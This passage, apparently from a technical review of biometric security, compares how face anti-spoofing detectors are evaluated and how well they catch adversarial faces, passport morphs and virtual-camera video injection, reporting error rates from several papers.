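AOPAD and MC-LBP-SVM have almost the same average error, but AOPAD rejects more than a quarter of genuine users, while MC-LBP-SVM accepts more than a third of unfamiliar spoofs. Much of this difference comes from their thresholds. AOPAD's setting treats 21% of its live training faces as anomalies. With a threshold based on labelled spoofs, its average error was 8.5%.

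Bastos's group warns that the comparison isn't fully fair, because the other detectors used labelled spoofs. AOPAD's test also used only 1,326 of the 1,941 WMCA videos, those with matching infrared images in the other collection.

These figures for AOPAD combine all kinds of spoof into a single rate, so an operator cannot tell from them which kinds get through. If the ten kinds in HQ-WMCA had equal numbers of videos, an acceptance rate of 7.1% could mean that AOPAD accepted 7.1% of each kind, or that it accepted 71% of the wigs and no other spoofs.

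### Why standards ask for the worst kind

In the second case, an attacker wearing a wig would get in 71% of the time, and ISO/IEC's rule of judging a system by the kind of spoof it detects worst would reveal that weakness.

A mean HTER can hide it even better, because it averages twice. Take a detector tested on fourteen kinds that rejects 0.38% of live faces each time. It catches every spoof of thirteen kinds but accepts 80% of the fourteenth. Its HTER is 0.19% on each of the thirteen kinds and (80 + 0.38) / 2 = 40.19% on the last, so the mean is

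(13 × 0.19 + 40.19) / 14 = 3.05%.

That is lower than CP-JEPA's mean of 3.36%, but four out of five attackers using the right kind of spoof would get in. CP-JEPA accepted at most a quarter of the spoofs of any withheld kind, so it would be the safer choice.

The mean error also depends on which kinds of spoof the testers include. If SiW-Mv2 contained ten more kinds of mask and CP-JEPA had an error of 0.19% on each, its mean error would fall from 3.36% to 2.04% without any improvement on make-up.

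In the CPG-PAD paper, Zhang's group measured how many live faces the detector rejects when its threshold lets through 1% of spoofs. It rejects 6.65% on average across the fourteen kinds of spoof, but 57.47%, or about 150 of the 261 live videos, for the "funny eye" covering. If the threshold lets through 5% of those spoofs instead, the detector rejects only 3.83% of live faces. A few convincing videos may explain the difference. With 65 spoof videos, a 1% limit allows none through, so the most convincing one sets the threshold.

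The main weakness of reporting a detector's error on the worst kind of spoof is the small number of samples of each kind. If a detector accepts none of 65 spoofs of some kind, its true acceptance rate could still be about 4.5%. When testers compare fourteen small samples, the highest error rate may be partly due to chance. They therefore need more videos of each kind to report the worst error than to report an average.

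An average across kinds of spoof is useful if its weights match the attacks that an operator meets. It estimates how many attacks will succeed next month if attackers don't change their methods. A bank that mostly sees printed photographs might reasonably prefer a detector that is excellent on prints and mediocre on silicone masks, which cost more to make. The bank would still need the separate rate for each kind of spoof to know how often masks would get past the detector.

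Buyers of consumer products rarely have those rates. Which? tested phones with printed photographs, so a phone that passed could still unlock for someone wearing a mask of the owner's face.

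## Detecting digitally altered face images

Most spoof detectors rely on traces of paper, glass or silicone. An altered image file may contain none of these, because it can begin as an ordinary photograph of a live person. The attacker changes some of its pixels so that a face matcher fails to recognise the person or matches them to someone else, then injects the file into the system, bypassing the camera.

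Deb, Liu and Jain (2021), in *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, measured how existing detectors handle attacks they were not built for. They set each detector to flag 0.2% of genuine images and tested it on spoofs, adversarial faces, and faces swapped, edited or generated by software.

| Detector | Built for | Spoofs flagged | Adversarial faces flagged | Swapped, edited or generated faces flagged |
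|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRFCN | Spoofs | 93.19% | 0.25% | 0.76% |
| FaceGuard | Adversarial faces | 0.58% | 99.91% | 22.28% |
| FFD | Swapped, edited or generated faces | 1.25% | 9.49% | 94.57% |

The spoof detector flagged adversarial faces about as often as genuine ones, so it provided practically no protection against them.

The three detectors can be run together, but their false alarms add up, so the thresholds have to rise. When Deb and colleagues took the highest of the three scores and again allowed 0.2% false alarms, the combination caught only 57% of spoofs. A single network trained on labelled examples of all 25 kinds of attack caught 94.73% overall.

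### Making practice alterations from real faces

Some spoof detectors are built using only live images and train on imitation spoofs made from them. Developers can train a detector for altered images in the same way. A program alters some genuine photographs, and a classifier learns to separate them from the untouched ones. The developers still have to decide what the alterations should look like.

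Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, altered half of their training faces with three patterns:

1. Point noise changes each pixel independently by a small random amount.
2. Block noise applies the same random change to a whole neighbourhood of pixels.
3. Colour patches are small areas of gradually changing colour, which the program adds to the most detailed parts of the eyes, nose and mouth.

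The first two imitate gradient-based attacks, which calculate how each pixel affects the face matcher and adjust the pixel accordingly. The program limits this noise to 5/255 of the brightness range, so a pixel with brightness 100 ends up between 95 and 105. The patches imitate attacks that use an image-generating network. Wang's group reasoned that such networks mostly alter detailed regions, because face matchers rely most on those regions.

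A faint patch may affect only a small part of the face. The detector therefore divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid, scores how suspicious each area is, and keeps the highest score. If one area scores 10 and the other 48 score 0, the average is only about 0.2, but the maximum is 10. On Adv-Makeup, an attack that uses an image generator, taking the maximum instead of the average raised the AUC from 0.898 to 0.951.

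A further step fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of genuine faces, draws synthetic examples from its low-probability edge, and trains the detector to treat them as suspicious. This raised the AUC on Adv-Makeup to 0.966.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on photographs from LFW, which covers 5,749 people, and CelebA-HQ, which has 30,000 high-resolution images. The attacks targeted ArcFace, a widely used face matcher. For each attack, they used 1,000 genuine and 1,000 altered images. Against eight gradient-based attacks, the AUC was at least 0.997 on LFW and between 0.917 and 0.997 on CelebA-HQ. Against AMT-GAN, the other attack that uses an image generator, it was 0.897. They report no false positive rate at a working threshold.

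### Training against a changing generator

FaceGuard replaces the hand-designed patterns with a network that learns to make its own alterations. Deb, Liu and Jain (2020), in *FaceGuard*, describe a generator G that receives a genuine face x and a list of random numbers z. The altered face is

x_adv = x + G(x, z).

Training adjusts G to lower a face matcher's similarity score for x and x_adv while keeping the change small. It also pushes G toward producing different alterations for different values of z instead of repeating one pattern.

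The detector trains alongside the generator, using genuine faces and the generator's latest output. A detector trained only on the output of a finished generator was 52% accurate on an attack called AdvFaces, where guessing would give 50%. Training the two together raised accuracy to 99.84%.

A separate network scores how realistic the generator's images look, so the generator is not trained to fool the detector. When Deb and colleagues used the detector to score realism as well, the generator made images so close to genuine ones that the detector's accuracy fell to 50%.

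FaceGuard was trained on about half a million photographs from one collection and tested on three others, with six attacks not used in its training. Its accuracy was 99.81% on LFW, 98.73% on CelebA and 99.35% on FFHQ. On LFW, it flagged 28 of 9,164 genuine faces (0.3%) and missed 46 of 54,984 altered ones. The best of several existing detectors averaged 97.54% on LFW after training on labelled examples of all six attacks.

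AdvFaces also uses a generator to alter images, and two of FaceGuard's three inventors helped develop it. Its alterations may therefore resemble the ones FaceGuard was trained on more closely than those of an attack developed by other people would. Neither Wang's group nor Deb's reports a test against an attacker who knew about the detector, and such attackers have defeated many detectors with similar scores.

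### Attacks unlike the practice alterations

Both methods assume that the alterations used in training resemble real ones. Wang's group tested this by training simpler detectors on one pattern at a time. The table gives their AUCs on CelebA-HQ. The last row is for the complete detector, which adds the grid and the imaginary examples. TIM is a gradient-based attack that smooths its changes across neighbouring pixels.

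| Practice alterations | Fast gradient sign | TIM | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point noise only | 0.996 | 0.645 | 0.508 | 0.501 |
| Block noise only | 0.814 | 0.989 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| Colour patches only | 0.655 | 0.707 | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| All three | 0.997 | 0.962 | 0.966 | 0.897 |

The assumption holds only within a family of attacks. A detector trained on point noise detects the fast gradient sign method very well, but performs at about chance on both attacks that use image generators. The complete detector does well because its designers anticipated each family in the test. They had studied how similar existing attacks are, so known attacks influenced the design even though none appeared in training.

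The detector also worked on some attacks beyond those being imitated, with AUCs of 0.998 for adversarial stickers, 0.924 for adversarial glasses and 0.986 for adversarial face masks. These additions put conspicuous edges and colours on the face, which may make them fairly similar to the patches.

FaceGuard's misses also suggest that its practice alterations prepare it less well for warped faces. Of the 46 altered faces it missed on LFW, 44 came from an attack that warps the face instead of adding a pattern to it, though it still caught more than 99% of warped faces. Swapped, edited and generated faces were much harder to detect (22.28% in the first table).

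Builders can also train detectors on more kinds of simulated attack. In *Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues*, He, Liang and colleagues (2024) altered live faces to imitate both spoofs and digital attacks, and won a competition for detecting the two together. But unfamiliar edits remain difficult even for detectors that learn from labelled attacks. In *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025), one such detector was 72.36% accurate on a type of deepfake that changes a person's attributes and was absent from its training data.

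Wang's group limited the gradient-based attacks to a strength of 5/255. In the group's separate measurements, fewer than 2% of images altered at that strength fooled ArcFace, so the detector was mostly catching failed attacks. At 10/255, one attack succeeded 83% of the time. Stronger alterations are probably easier to detect, since a simpler detector trained on fast gradient sign images at 5/255 caught all those at 10/255, but the paper doesn't report this test for the complete detector.

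FaceGuard's test is more convincing on this point. Its six attacks cut the share of matching pairs that ArcFace recognised from 99.82% to 34.27%.

### Compression and resizing

Apps and websites often compress and shrink photographs before a detector receives them. Neither paper measures how this affects detection. JPEG compression discards faint detail within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so it could erase point noise. It could also leave visible block edges in genuine photographs, and a detector trained on block noise might flag those photographs as altered.

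Compressing an altered image doesn't necessarily make the attack harmless. In the FaceGuard paper, a defence based on JPEG compression raised ArcFace's recognition rate under attack only from 34.27% to 41.77%. Compression might therefore remove the traces that a detector needs while leaving much of the attack's effect.

Both groups resized their images to a fixed size before detection, but didn't test other sizes. Wang's group found that a detector trained on LFW failed on altered faces from CelebA-HQ. Resizing may be part of the reason, since the two collections differ in resolution as well as background. FaceGuard transferred much better between collections, perhaps because it was trained on far more photographs.

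### Morphs in passport photographs

A morph is a blend of two people's faces that a face matcher will match to either of them. If an accomplice gets a morph into his passport, the other person can travel on it. A spoof detector at the border won't catch this, because the camera records the traveller's real, live face and the false image is in the passport.

*R-FLoRA* (2026) divides morph detectors into single-image and differential ones. A single-image detector examines only the submitted photograph, while a differential detector can compare it with a trusted photograph of the same person, such as one taken at the border.

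Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *SRL-MAD*, built a single-image detector that learns only from genuine images. It uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine texture. In natural images, the strength S of these waves falls with their frequency f roughly as

log S ≈ a + b log f.

SRL-MAD fits a curve with parameters a and b to the strengths of the waves in each photograph, then subtracts it. The remainder, called the frequency residue, shows which waves are stronger or weaker than the curve predicts. Blending two faces can leave such irregularities.

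The detector sorts the residue into rings of similar frequency and learns a weight for each value within a ring. It combines the rings into low, middle and high bands, compresses these to a single number, and learns to rebuild the residue from that number. The number is the score, and morphs should score differently from genuine photographs. Many earlier detectors used the rebuilding error as the score, but researchers had found that morphs can be easier to rebuild than genuine faces.

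The training images treated as genuine were computer-generated faces of people who don't exist. The three comparison detectors in the table were also trained on labelled morphs of such faces, made with OpenCV. All figures are equal error rates in per cent.

| Test photographs and morphing method | SRL-MAD | PW-MAD | MADation | MixFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET, FaceMorpher | 16.47 | 8.36 | 7.08 | 19.99 |
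| FERET, OpenCV | 5.51 | 16.09 | 15.00 | 20.62 |
| FERET, StyleGAN2 | 1.92 | 20.91 | 21.66 | 36.64 |
| FRLL, AMSL | 0.00 | 4.43 | 27.94 | 31.03 |
| FRLL, FaceMorpher | 0.12 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 8.37 |
| FRLL, OpenCV | 5.78 | 2.46 | 1.47 | 9.85 |
| FRLL, StyleGAN2 | 13.01 | 17.24 | 19.61 | 38.92 |
| FRLL, Webmorph | 0.00 | 9.85 | 24.51 | 31.03 |
| MorDIFF, diffusion model | 0.00 | 11.27 | 24.02 | 5.88 |
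| Mean | 4.76 | 10.29 | 15.86 | 22.48 |

SRL-MAD has the lowest mean and avoids the large errors that the other detectors make on unfamiliar morphs. But it does worse than PW-MAD and MADation on two of the nine sets, and it has a serious weakness that the means don't show. On the FaceMorpher images from FERET, SRL-MAD rejects 37.89% of genuine photographs when its threshold is set to let through 5% of morphs. Finding that threshold also requires labelled morphs.

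SelfMAD++, which trains on morphing traces it generates, averaged about 1% on the same sets. Training on these traces therefore worked better here than training on genuine images alone, presumably because they resembled the traces left by the morphing methods in the test.

Paulo and colleagues used 500 × 500 pixel images because earlier work suggested that larger images preserve more morphing traces. They didn't test photographs that had been compressed, or printed and scanned. Both processes change the frequencies that SRL-MAD measures, and passport photographs commonly go through one or both.

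### Injected video

In online identity checks, attackers use virtual cameras, which are fake webcam programs that can supply a prepared video or a live face swap. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect these programs without examining the images they supply.

One method uses a web page that requests changes to the camera's frame height and frame rate, sometimes to unusual values such as a height of 1,001 pixels. The page then compares the requested setting with the reported and actual ones, and times the response. Real cameras often take longer to change settings than virtual ones. In one pair of sessions, a real camera took more than 90 time units for four of six changes, while a virtual camera made every change in less than 2.

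The detector was trained on recorded sessions labeled as genuine or as attacks, so it isn't label-free. The full collection had 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The detector rejects 14.6% of genuine users when its threshold lets through 10% of attacks, and 68.3% when it lets through only 1%. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work for a company that sells identity checks, suggest using it at a lenient setting alongside other tests. They also report better results with more training data.

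Different checks receive different evidence, so the route that a false image takes limits which ones can help:

| False image | Altered-face detector on the server | Virtual-camera check |
|---|---|---|
| Altered face sent through a virtual camera | Receives the alteration | Can detect the virtual camera |
| Altered face inserted after the browser | Receives the alteration | Has no virtual camera to detect |
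| Unaltered recording sent through a virtual camera | Receives the video, but it has no alteration | Can detect the virtual camera |
| Morph submitted with a passport application | Receives it only if the passport office runs the detector | Has no camera session to test |

An altered-face detector that runs on the phone, before the point of injection, would receive only the genuine camera images. A detector on the server could still miss altered faces. FaceGuard, for example, would receive a live face swap there, but it flagged fewer than a quarter of the swapped, edited and generated faces in the 2021 test. A heartbeat check could also miss the swap, because the impostor's own heartbeat may survive in the video.
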